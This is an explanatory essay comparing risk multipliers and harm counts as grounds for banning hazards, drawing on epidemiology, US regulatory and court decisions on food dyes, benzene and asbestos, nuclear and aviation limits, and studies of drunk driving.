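# Risk Multipliers and Harm Counts as Grounds for Banning Hazardous Activities

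## What do a risk multiplier and a harm count each measure?

A risk multiplier and a harm count both measure how dangerous an activity is. The multiplier is a person's chance of harm with the activity divided by the chance without it. The harm count is the number of additional deaths or injuries the activity causes in a population over a stated period. An activity can multiply a danger many times and still harm almost nobody, because the danger was tiny to begin with or because few people take part, while another can kill thousands by raising a common danger by a few per cent. Lawmakers considering a ban hear arguments based on both figures, and people in public health, law and ethics disagree about which one a ban should be based on. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the harms people fear from it are catastrophes with almost no track record.

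### The quantities and how they fit together

The baseline risk is the probability of a harm without the activity. The risk multiplier, which epidemiologists call the relative risk or risk ratio, is the risk with the activity divided by the baseline. The excess risk, or risk difference, is the risk with the activity minus the baseline. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) gives the example of a treatment that lowers mortality from 3% to 1%. The untreated die at three times the rate of the treated, and their mortality is 2 percentage points higher. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds large and the second may not.

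A little algebra connects them. The excess risk equals the baseline multiplied by (multiplier − 1), and multiplying that by the number of people who take part gives the total:

excess cases = people exposed × baseline risk × (multiplier − 1)

This total is the harm count when the cases are deaths or injuries over a stated period. The formula holds only if the activity causes the increase and the baseline is that of the people who take part, who may be healthier or sicker than average.

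Two other common measures come from the same quantities. The number needed to harm is how many people must take part, on average, for one extra person to suffer the harm. It equals 1 divided by the excess risk. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among participants that would not have happened without the activity. It equals the excess risk divided by the participants' total risk, which simplifies to (multiplier − 1) ÷ multiplier because the baseline cancels. Converting the multiplier or the attributable fraction into the excess risk or the number needed to harm, or the reverse, requires the baseline.

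Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the average number of people it would kill. For everyday hazards, this figure is close to the yearly death toll because many small independent chances average out. The two can differ widely when events are rare and large. A plant with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 20,000 people has 2 expected deaths a year, but there is a 99% chance that a century of records would show none.

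### Two invented activities

Suppose Activity A multiplies a one-in-a-million yearly risk by 10, and 100,000 people do it. Activity B multiplies a one-in-100 yearly risk by 1.1, and 50 million people do it.

| | Activity A | Activity B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk multiplier | 10 | 1.1 |
| Excess risk per person per year | 9 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
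| Number needed to harm (over a year) | about 111,000 | 1,000 |
| Attributable fraction | 90% | about 9% |
| People taking part | 100,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Excess cases per year | 0.9 | 50,000 |

A causes 100,000 × 0.000001 × 9 = 0.9 extra cases a year, and B causes 50,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 50,000. Although A has a much higher risk multiplier, B causes more than 55,000 times as many extra cases.

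That factor reflects both the number of participants, which is 500 times as high for B, and the excess risk to each participant, which is about 111 times as high. If 50 million people took up A, it would cause 450 extra cases a year, and if B shrank to 100,000 participants, its toll would fall to 100, but the risk to each participant would not change in either case. The ratio, the excess per person or per act, and the total are therefore separate quantities. People who talk about "absolute risk" often switch between the excess and the total, though the total partly depends on how popular the activity is.

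The ranking also depends on whether risk is measured per person or per act. If people do A once a year and B every day, the excess risk per act is 9 in a million for A and about 2.7 in a million for B, so a single act of A is more dangerous even though a year of B is far more dangerous than a year of A. Lawmakers who punish acts and a health agency that counts cases can therefore rank the two activities differently from the same table without either being wrong.

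Real death rates show the same pattern. Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, reprints rates from a study that followed 187,783 American men for 44 months in the 1950s. Per 100,000 men per year, lung cancer killed 104 smokers and 10 non-smokers, a multiplier of 10.7 and a difference of 94 deaths. Coronary artery disease killed 879 smokers and 516 non-smokers, a multiplier of 1.7 but a difference of 363 deaths. If smoking caused both differences, as doctors now accept, it killed nearly four times as many of these men through coronary artery disease as through lung cancer.

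### Why epidemiologists report ratios

Researchers report ratios partly for convenience. Many studies of rare diseases are case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people who already have the disease and compare their past exposures with those of people who do not. This design often yields a ratio but no baseline. Standard statistical software also produces ratios by default. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, suspect that this convenience explains much of the practice. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) also cite the historical frequency of case-control studies, along with a belief that multiplication reflects the underlying biology.

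The more serious reason is that ratios tend to carry over better from one population to another. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, rework old data on blood-pressure drugs and stroke. The drugs cut the five-year risk to 0.6 times its former level both in patients with a high baseline (about 200 strokes per 1,000) and in patients with a low one (15 per 1,000), so treatment prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 people in the first group and 6 in the second. *Potential Similarity of Serum Cholesterol Multivariate Coefficients*, a review of the Seven Countries Study, reports that the relative risks of fatal heart disease associated with cholesterol were similar in populations with different death rates. Spiegelman and VanderWeele (2017), in *Evaluating public health interventions*, conclude that multiplicative models often fit the data well, and that a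 difference measured in a high-risk group will therefore mislead anyone who applies it to the general public.

Researchers have not settled how general this is. VanderWeele and Knol cite a survey of 125 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies) in which 47% showed statistically significant variation between studies on the difference scale, against 35% for odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when the outcome is rare. But a test can detect variation more easily on one scale than on another even when the real variation is no greater. In *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele questioned on similar grounds whether such results show that risk differences vary more. In a later exchange, Poole, Shrier and colleagues still held that the claim needed more evidence.

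Colnet and colleagues go further and argue that the risk difference is generally easier to carry from one population to another, because an analyst has to adjust only for traits that change the effect and can ignore those that change only the baseline. One of their models, inspired by Russian roulette, applies directly to hazardous activities. The gun adds a cause of death that doesn't depend on the player's health. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of survival falls to five-sixths of what it was, for a healthy twenty-year-old and a dying man alike. The risk multiplier is enormous for the first and modest for the second, so using one person's multiplier for the other would be badly wrong. The risk difference is stable when a hazard adds a new route to harm and the baseline is low, while the multiplier is stable when a hazard amplifies a process already under way, as high blood pressure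 seems to do with stroke. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how the activity causes harm to know which figure to carry over.

Ratios are also sensitive to which cases the baseline includes. Poole gives an example with true risks of 2% and 1% and a diagnostic test that wrongly labels 2% of healthy people as sick. The false cases add almost equally to both groups, so the apparent multiplier drops from 2.0 to 1.3 while the difference hardly changes. A similar issue was central to a dispute over a colonoscopy trial. In *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials*, the risk ratio ranges from 0.48 to 0.82 depending on how many pre-existing cancers the analyst excludes, but the risk difference is the same in every scenario.

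### Why public-health decisions need differences

Epidemiologists compare risks either by their ratio, on a multiplicative scale, or by their difference, on an additive scale. The two scales can lead to opposite priorities. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 1.1 per 1,000 for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45 with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and 4.7 for smokers, so a ranking by ratios would put non-smokers' homes first for asbestos removal. But clearing smokers' homes first would prevent more cases, because asbestos added 35.5 cases per 1,000 smokers and only 5.6 per 1,000 non-smokers.

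Even a constant multiplier can mislead when baseline risks differ. Women with factor V Leiden, an inherited clotting trait, have roughly seven times the usual risk of a blood clot in a vein, and oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in women with and without the trait. The pill therefore adds about seven times as many clots per woman among those with the trait, but a doctor who looked only at the multiplier might conclude that the trait is irrelevant to prescribing.

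*Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures* (Sprenger and Stegenga, 2017) proves that a risk ratio alone cannot determine which treatment is better for a patient who chooses by expected utility (the average value of a treatment's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). For given drawbacks and benefits, the better choice depends on whether the risk difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Any given ratio can produce a difference above or below that threshold, depending on the baseline risk.

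The same argument applies to bans. Suppose a government values preventing one case at $10 million. Activity A then does net harm only if it is worth less than $90 a year to the average participant, and Activity B only if it is worth less than $10,000. The multipliers of 10 and 1.1 affect these thresholds only when combined with a baseline risk. The number of participants does not affect them, which is a problem for anyone who would base a ban on the harm count alone. The count does show how much harm a ban could prevent, and so whether the ban would justify the cost of enforcement. All this assumes that expected utility is the right standard. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose others to danger without their consent can accept the algebra and still reject the conclusion.

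Poole traces the textbook rule, which uses ratios to judge causation and differences to judge impact, to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, written while statisticians were still arguing over whether smoking caused lung cancer. He accepts using differences to judge impact but thinks the arguments for using ratios to judge causation were faulty. One rival explanation for heart disease among smokers was temperament, since 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers reported very often feeling like smashing things. The ratio, about 2.6, is large enough on paper to account for a multiplier of 1.7. But the difference is only 1.2 percentage points, about the size of the gap in coronary deaths, so bad temper would have had to make such a death almost certain to explain that gap. Poole conjectures, but cannot prove, that neglecting differences delayed agreement that smoking causes coronary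 disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. If he is right, the focus on multipliers hid the larger death toll for years.

*Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children* (2022), a malaria study, disputes the view that differences suit public health best, arguing that absolute changes shrink as a disease becomes rare, just when an elimination programme most needs to measure its progress. The usual advice is to report both the ratio and the difference. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* notes that CONSORT and STROBE, two widely used reporting standards for medical research, recommend this, and gives the example of a programme that doubles the uptake of malaria testing, but only from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the local baseline is known, an analyst can often take the ratio from a study elsewhere, apply it to that baseline and base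 the decision on the resulting difference.

### Bans and lesser restrictions

A ban makes an activity illegal. A licence allows the activity only for people who meet a condition, such as passing a test. Restricted access limits who can obtain a product or capability, as prescription rules do for medicines. Required safeguards let everyone do the activity but change how they do it, as when a law requires guards on machines.

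These measures act on different terms of the formula. A ban that everyone obeys reduces the number of participants to zero. A licence or an access rule reduces that number and may also lower the multiplier by keeping out the people most likely to cause harm. Safeguards reduce the excess risk for those who remain. A safeguard that halved the excess risk of Activity B would prevent 25,000 cases a year and let 50 million people carry on, whereas a perfectly enforced ban on Activity A would prevent fewer than one case a year. A high harm count is therefore a much stronger reason to reduce an activity's harm in some way than to ban the activity.

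### The dispute

People who would ban activities by harm count argue that the law exists to prevent deaths and injuries, and that a large multiple of a negligible risk is still negligible. People who would ban by multiplier reply that using a count would let individuals do very dangerous things just because few others do them. Their usual example is drunk driving, which has a high multiplier. AI is hard to judge by either measure. A forecast that AI could make a man-made epidemic five times as likely gives a multiplier, but nobody has measured the baseline well, so the expected number of deaths could be negligible or intolerable. A count of past victims is little help because it can stay at zero until the event that a ban was supposed to prevent. The number of people using the system doesn't measure how many are exposed either, because an epidemic caused by one user could reach people who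 have never used it.

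## What must regulators show before banning a hazard?

Different laws require regulators to prove different things before banning a hazard. Some American statutes require a ban on any additive that causes cancer, however rarely. Others require proof that the risk to exposed people is significant, or that the deaths a ban would avert justify its cost. Nuclear and aviation regulators apply numerical limits. Most of these tests depend on the excess risk to each exposed person, and none relies on either the risk multiplier or the harm count alone.

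### Any added cancer risk: the Delaney Clause

In the United States, a colour additive is illegal in food until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists it as safe. Safe ordinarily means "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which the FDA judges from how much of the additive people eat, what related substances they eat with it, and the safety margins that experts apply to animal tests. Under the Delaney Clause, however, the FDA must treat an additive as unsafe regardless of those factors if it finds that the additive can "induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress enacted the clause for colour additives in 1960, according to an FDA bulletin, and had passed a similar one for other food additives two years earlier.

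Regulators twice tried to read an exception for negligible risks into these clauses, and the courts refused both times. In Public Citizen v. Young (1987), the FDA argued that it could approve a colour additive whose cancer risk was de minimis, or too small to matter. A federal appeals court replied that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". The later case concerned benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, four pesticides that then counted as food additives. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved them when there was no evidence that they caused cancer, found in 1988 that they did, and kept the approvals because it thought the risk negligible. The court held that this violated the clause. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause but left the rule for additives unchanged.

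The FDA's decision on Red No. 3, a dye also called erythrosine, shows how little room that rule leaves. The dye had been on the government's approved list since 1907. In an order in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA revoked its approval for food and swallowed medicines because two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats on high doses. Yet the agency accepted most of the scientific case for keeping the dye. The tumours seem to arise through a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people. Researchers did not find them in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs of either sex. The heaviest human consumption is 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and male rats showed no relevant hormonal effect at 35.8 milligrams. (The FDA calls this a 210-fold margin, though its two figures give about 143.)

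The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard but that it still had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law" (FDA, 2025). It told one commenter that it had no discretion to consider alternatives. Food makers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers have until January 18, 2028.

The Delaney Clause, then, requires a ban if a properly designed test in any species finds any excess risk, which is the same as finding a multiplier above 1. The size of the multiplier, the size of the excess risk and the number of people exposed do not matter. One commenter told the FDA that a ban would not significantly reduce the risk to the public, and the agency's reply did not dispute this.

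A rule this blunt is easiest to defend when the product has little value. A dye only changes how food looks, so shoppers lose almost nothing from a mistaken ban. The rule also spares the FDA from extrapolating from rats on huge doses to people on tiny ones, which is the source of much of the scientific uncertainty. The objection is that it directs regulatory effort at harms that may not exist. It also bans an additive with a one-in-a-billion cancer risk even if manufacturers replace it with something riskier in other respects.

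Lists of carcinogens can lead people to make the same jump from evidence to prohibition. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer at some exposure, not by how much cancer they cause. In 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", alongside tobacco smoke and asbestos, and some newspapers mistakenly took this to mean that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. IARC's experts estimated that each 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%, a multiplier of 1.18, compared with 10.7 for smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s study. When it explained the classification, the WHO cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco.

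A small multiplier can still add a nontrivial risk. About 4% of Americans develop colorectal cancer during their lives. If that is the right baseline and the meat is the cause, eating 50 grams a day adds about 0.7 percentage points, or 7 cases per 1,000 people who eat that much. Nobody has shown an effect close to that size for Red No. 3, yet American law is about to remove the dye from food and not the meat.

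### Significant risk: the Benzene decision

The U.S. Supreme Court refused to interpret American workplace law as requiring zero risk. Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, and at high exposures it causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for workplaces, cut the permitted concentration from 10 parts per million of air to 1 and banned skin contact with liquids containing benzene. OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and set the limit as low as industry could manage. In the 1980 Benzene decision, the Court upheld a lower court's decision to strike down both rules.

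Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, and three other justices joined its central parts. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore must find that a workplace poses a significant risk before it can impose a permanent standard. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the different ground that Congress had given OSHA no usable guidance on how strictly to regulate.

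OSHA had evidence of some large risk multipliers for benzene. A government study of two rubber-film plants in Ohio found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, where 1.4 would be expected. Another study found a ninefold increase in leukaemia among heavily exposed rubber workers, and Turkish shoemakers had 13 cases per 100,000 against an expected 6. But the shoemakers had breathed between 150 and 650 ppm, and inspectors had recorded well over 100 ppm at one of the Ohio plants. OSHA admitted that it could not tie the excess deaths in Ohio to any particular level of exposure. The fivefold increase there was therefore good evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but it did little to show how dangerous benzene is at 10 ppm.

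An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA declined to rely on this estimate. Stevens noted that the agency might have argued that even two deaths were worth preventing, but it had made no such finding. The Court expressed no opinion on which findings would have been enough.

In a passage that only three justices signed, Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. He added that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could err on the side of overprotection when the science was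 uncertain. The one-in-a-thousand figure has nonetheless become a rough benchmark for OSHA. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the decision as instrumental in defining acceptable risk at work. They cite workers' wages and other benefits as a reason for tolerating more risk there than elsewhere.

The two illustrations use different units, one a risk per drink and the other a risk from regular exposure, and this matters more than the opinion suggests. Someone who took five such drinks a day for 70 years would run a risk of about 1 in 8,000. If all 226 million Americans of 1980 had done so, about 410 a year would have died. The example was also close to a real case. Chlorination leaves by-products called trihalomethanes in drinking water, and the EPA had limited them in 1979. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved*, a table of American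 safety rules, lists the yearly risk to a person exposed to them as 6 in a million and the lives saved by the limit as 322 a year.

The industry witness's figure of two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1 in 90,000 per worker. If that risk stayed constant over a 45-year career, it would add up to 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The witness's figure was an upper bound, so the true risk might have been far lower. OSHA later produced its own numerical estimates and brought back the 1 ppm limit in 1987.

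The Benzene test thus measures the excess risk to a worker, usually over a working life. The opinion sets no minimum number of victims, and such a test can rank hazards very differently from a death toll. In the same table of safety rules, workers in underground construction faced a yearly risk of 1.6 in 1,000, and a rule to protect them would save about 8 lives a year. Air travellers faced a yearly risk from cabin fires of 6.5 in 100 million, about 25,000 times lower, but a rule on cabin fire protection would save 15 lives a year. Both rules were cheap, at $300,000 and $200,000 per life saved, respectively, in 1984 dollars. A regulator who looked only for significant individual risks would protect the construction workers but might never protect the passengers.

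### Harm weighed against cost: the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict or ban chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk", which meant that the agency had to consider costs as well as deaths. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that banned nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would avert 202 deaths, or 148 after discounting (giving future effects less weight than present ones). The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, or between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per death averted, depending on which figures one uses.

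Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The judges' opinion, the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), goes through the EPA's estimates product by product:

| Product | Deaths averted over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
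| Pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes and other friction products accounted for most of the remaining benefit, with more than 102 deaths averted (after discounting) at a comparatively low cost. The average therefore obscured the difference between a cheap ban on brakes and some extremely expensive bans on building materials. The judges said the EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review "was meaningless".

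Cost was only part of the EPA's problem, because the act also required the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. A total ban was the most burdensome on the list. The EPA had compared a world with no further regulation under the act and a world with no asbestos manufacturing. It had not calculated how many deaths labels, partial bans or tighter controls could avert, or what those measures would cost. "Few indeed are the products," the judges wrote, that are so safe that banning them would not make the world safer still. The court held that the agency had to consider the options in order, starting with the mildest, and could ban a product only if no milder option would protect people adequately.

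The EPA had also not properly examined what people would use instead. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes if the only dispute had been over the EPA's figures. But the agency had credible evidence that non-asbestos replacement brakes might cause more road deaths, and it had not studied the question. It had also estimated that plants making PVC, the likely replacement for asbestos pipe, might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, while a ban on asbestos pipe would avert less than one. The court said that a death counts the same whichever product causes it.

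Although cost per death averted includes a count of deaths, it depends little on the size of the market. If twice as many builders used asbestos shingles, a ban would avert about twice as many deaths and cost about twice as much. As with the thresholds for Activities A and B, the result depends on how the excess risk from each use compares with the value of that use. When the EPA cited the large number of people exposed as an additional reason for a ban, the court noted that probable harm is already risk multiplied by exposure, so the agency was counting exposure twice. The total number of lives saved mattered only in a limited way. The judges said the EPA had "a particular need" to examine alternatives where a ban would save less than one statistical life.

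The figures in the table depend heavily on the EPA's choice to count benefits over 13 years. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still have been at risk for more than 30 years after the EPA stopped counting. The agency argued that lives saved later justified the high costs. The court reasonably refused to let it rely on benefits it had chosen not to estimate, but leaving out those benefits means the costs per death in the table may be too high.

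The EPA did win one argument that matters for harms that have not happened yet. It had banned some products that American companies no longer made, along with uses that nobody had invented yet. Manufacturers objected that the estimated risk from the abandoned products was zero. The court upheld this part of the ban because the act covered any substance that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. So a current death toll of zero did not rule out a ban, even under a law that required the EPA to weigh harm against cost.

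### The 2016 amendment and the new asbestos rule

Rothschild (2024), in a history of the case, writes that after 1991 the EPA never again tried to use the act to ban a chemical already on the market. Officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades about whether the cost-benefit requirement was to blame.

In 2016 Congress amended the act, deleting the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must impose restrictions that remove the unreasonable risk, and it considers costs when choosing among them. Bob Sussman, who represents the campaign group Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO), argues in its *Tracing the Path to Progress* that Congress gave the EPA this stronger authority "precisely so it could finally ban asbestos".

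The amendment brings the EPA's first step closer to the Benzene test. When the agency evaluated chrysotile, or white asbestos, it compared the lifetime cancer risk from each use with benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 for workers and 1 in a million for consumers. Both are much stricter than 1 in 1,000, and neither depends on how many people are exposed. In March 2024 the EPA issued a rule banning the known uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos that companies are known to import into the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

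Chemical manufacturers sued to weaken the rule and ADAO sued to strengthen it. Both challenges went to the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban. The EPA, by then under a new administration, considered rewriting the rule but dropped the plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In May 2026 the manufacturers dropped one of their three claims. A review by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), pointed out that the same court was also considering the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. It added that the EPA was planning to leave some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations.

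At the hearing on June 1, 2026, a government lawyer told the judges that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ever ban a chemical, according to ADAO (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA's Asbestos Case* (2026) reports that the judges also asked the industry, labour and health groups for evidence of standing, meaning proof that the rule injures them enough to let them sue. On June 9, ADAO (2026) asked permission to file four declarations on standing, and the EPA opposed the request. The court had not yet ruled on the challenges, and it could dismiss some or all of them for lack of standing without deciding what the 2016 amendment requires the EPA to prove.

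### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators publish numerical thresholds in advance instead of arguing about significance case by case. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two thresholds for the yearly risk that accidents at a nuclear site will kill any one person outside it. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is normally intolerable. Below 1 in a million, inspectors regard the risk as broadly acceptable and will not usually press for improvements. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The approach goes back to a 1988 paper by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

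These levels are for individual risk. Suppose that a factory exposed its neighbours to Activities A and B. B adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the upper level, so it would be intolerable despite its multiplier of 1.1. A has a multiplier of 10 but adds only 9 in a million, which falls in the middle band. The number of neighbours doesn't affect either result, even though a risk of 1 in a million a year would kill about 60 people annually if it reached 60 million. Regulators have separate limits for events that could kill many people at once.

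Aviation regulators limit the risk per hour of flight. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, any system failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers derived this limit from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

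Such a limit does not cap the number of crashes. If all hundred failures were exactly as likely as the guidance allows, aircraft that all complied with it would still have, on average, one disaster in 10 million hours of flying and ten in 100 million hours.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expresses its safety goals as ratios. Under its 1986 policy statement, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near a plant, should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. In the terms used earlier, the risk multiplier for each kind of death must be no more than 1.001, so:

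permitted excess risk = baseline risk × (1.001 − 1) = baseline risk × 0.001

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year when the commission set the goal. Multiplying that risk by the goal's ratio of 0.001 gives a limit of 5 in 10 million a year. The yearly risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000, which gives a limit of 2 in a million. The commission's staff use these two limits when they assess plants. Once the baseline is fixed, an engineer can check a reactor against an absolute limit without using the ratio again.

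If the baseline were not fixed, the limit would change for reasons unrelated to reactors. If deaths from road and other accidents halved, the permitted risk would also halve, even though the plants were no more dangerous than before. A plant in a district with twice the usual accident rate could be twice as dangerous as one elsewhere and still meet the goal.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The commission compared reactor accidents with all other accidents, which are common and well recorded. Had it compared them with other reactor accidents, the baseline for most people would have been almost zero, 0.1% of it would have been smaller still, and no plant could have passed. Measured in that way, the first reactor in a district has an infinite risk multiplier however safe it is. A limit stated as a ratio can therefore be lenient or impossible to meet depending on what the regulator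 counts as the same kind of harm. (The commission's goals are also aims for its own rule-making, and a plant does not automatically lose its licence for missing one.)

### Why injury suits use a doubled risk

Judges do rely on the multiplier in suits over past injuries. Someone with cancer who sues a chemical company must show that the chemical more likely than not caused the disease. When the main evidence is a study of large groups, many American courts look for a relative risk above 2. A federal appeals court applied this rule in Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995), a suit by families who blamed birth defects on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

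The threshold is a multiplier of 2 because the attributable fraction is then exactly 50%. That fraction does not depend on the baseline risk. This suits a court, because the plaintiff is already ill and how likely the illness was beforehand no longer matters. But a regulator considering a ban is deciding for people who are mostly still healthy, and for them the baseline matters a great deal.

Strong evidence that a hazard killed a particular worker may not justify a stricter exposure limit. The Ohio benzene study found seven deaths where 1.4 were expected. That gives an attributable fraction of 80%, so the family of one of those workers would have had strong evidence that benzene killed him. But OSHA could not use the same study to justify a 1 ppm limit, because it needed to know the risk to workers breathing 10 ppm.

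The rule can also leave the victims of a very harmful activity with nothing. In the 1950s study of American men, the attributable fraction for smokers was about 91% for lung cancer but 41% for coronary heart disease. A smoker with heart disease would have failed the test, even though heart disease accounted for more of smoking's toll than lung cancer did.

Epidemiologists criticise the rule even for deciding who caused a past injury. Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued that an exposure can bring on a disease earlier than a person would otherwise have developed it, and that the attributable fraction can miss such cases. Some courts therefore accept a multiplier below 2 if the plaintiff has other evidence, such as an unusually high exposure or the absence of other risk factors.

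In the case of the invented activities, anyone whom Activity A appeared to have harmed would win, but participants in Activity B who fell ill would all lose. B causes vastly more cases than A, but the chance that it caused any one participant's illness is only about 9%.

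## Why is drunk driving a crime when motorcycling is legal?

Drunk driving is a crime mainly because it endangers other people for a trip the driver could make by taxi or with a sober friend. Motorcycling is also far more dangerous per mile than travelling by car, but the rider is the person most likely to die. Neither the risk multiplier nor the harm count explains why the law treats the two differently. Drunk driving looks like the clearest case of a ban based on a multiplier, since alcohol makes a fatal crash many times more likely while the danger of any one trip stays tiny. But it also supports banning by harm count, since drunk drivers kill thousands of people a year.

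### How economists measured the multiplier

The obvious way to find the multiplier is to compare drunk drivers' share of fatal crashes with their share of traffic. Their share of traffic is hard to measure because, when researchers stop drivers at random and ask them to take a breath test, the drunkest drivers are the least likely to agree. If a survey misses drunk drivers, they look more dangerous than they are, because the same number of crashes is divided among too few people.

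Two economists, Levitt and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, found a method that needs only the records of fatal crashes between two cars. Suppose there are N drunk drivers on the road for every sober one, and a drunk driver is θ times as likely to make a fatal mistake on meeting another car. If drivers meet at random and either one can cause the crash, the three possible kinds of crash occur in these proportions:

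two drunk : one drunk and one sober : two sober = θN² : (θ + 1)N : 1

Squaring the middle term and dividing by the product of the other two removes N, the number that nobody can measure well:

(mixed crashes)² ÷ (two-drunk crashes × two-sober crashes) = (θ + 1)² ÷ θ

If drunk drivers were no more dangerous than sober ones, θ would be 1 and the result would be 4. A higher result means that one group causes more than its share of crashes. The formula gives the same result for a θ of 13 as for 1/13, so the method requires the assumption that drunk drivers are the more dangerous group. Once θ is known, the crash proportions also show how many drunk drivers are on the road.

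*Decomposing the Danger of Drinking Drivers*, a preliminary working paper by Dunn and Tefft (2014), gives figures for night-time crashes between 1983 and 1993. Of the two-car crashes, 44.1% involved two sober drivers, 48.4% involved one drunk and one sober driver, and 7.5% involved two drunk drivers. The formula gives 7.1, so θ is about 4.9.

This estimate is too low because it treats all the country's night traffic as one pool. Drunk drivers cluster at certain hours and in certain places, so they meet each other more often than they would by chance. The extra crashes between drunk drivers pull the estimate down. To correct for this, Levitt and Porter compared only drivers on the road in the same state and year, at the same hour, and in the same part of the week. They concluded that drivers with any alcohol in their blood were 7 times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and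 that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely. The usual legal limit at the time was a blood-alcohol level of 0.10%.

I would trust the 7 more than the 13.

The estimate for legally drunk drivers depends on blood tests, and Levitt and Porter used only states that had tested at least 95% of the drivers whom police judged impaired. That excluded almost 80% of their sample. If those states tested most because their drunk drivers were unusually dangerous, the national figure would be lower. Dunn and Tefft used the government's estimates for missing test results and got a multiplier of at least 9.7 for 1988–1993. In a later conference paper, *How dangerous are drinking drivers now?* (2016), they reported that they could not reproduce Levitt and Porter's 2001 results from the published description because the two analyses included different crashes, though this had little effect on the results.

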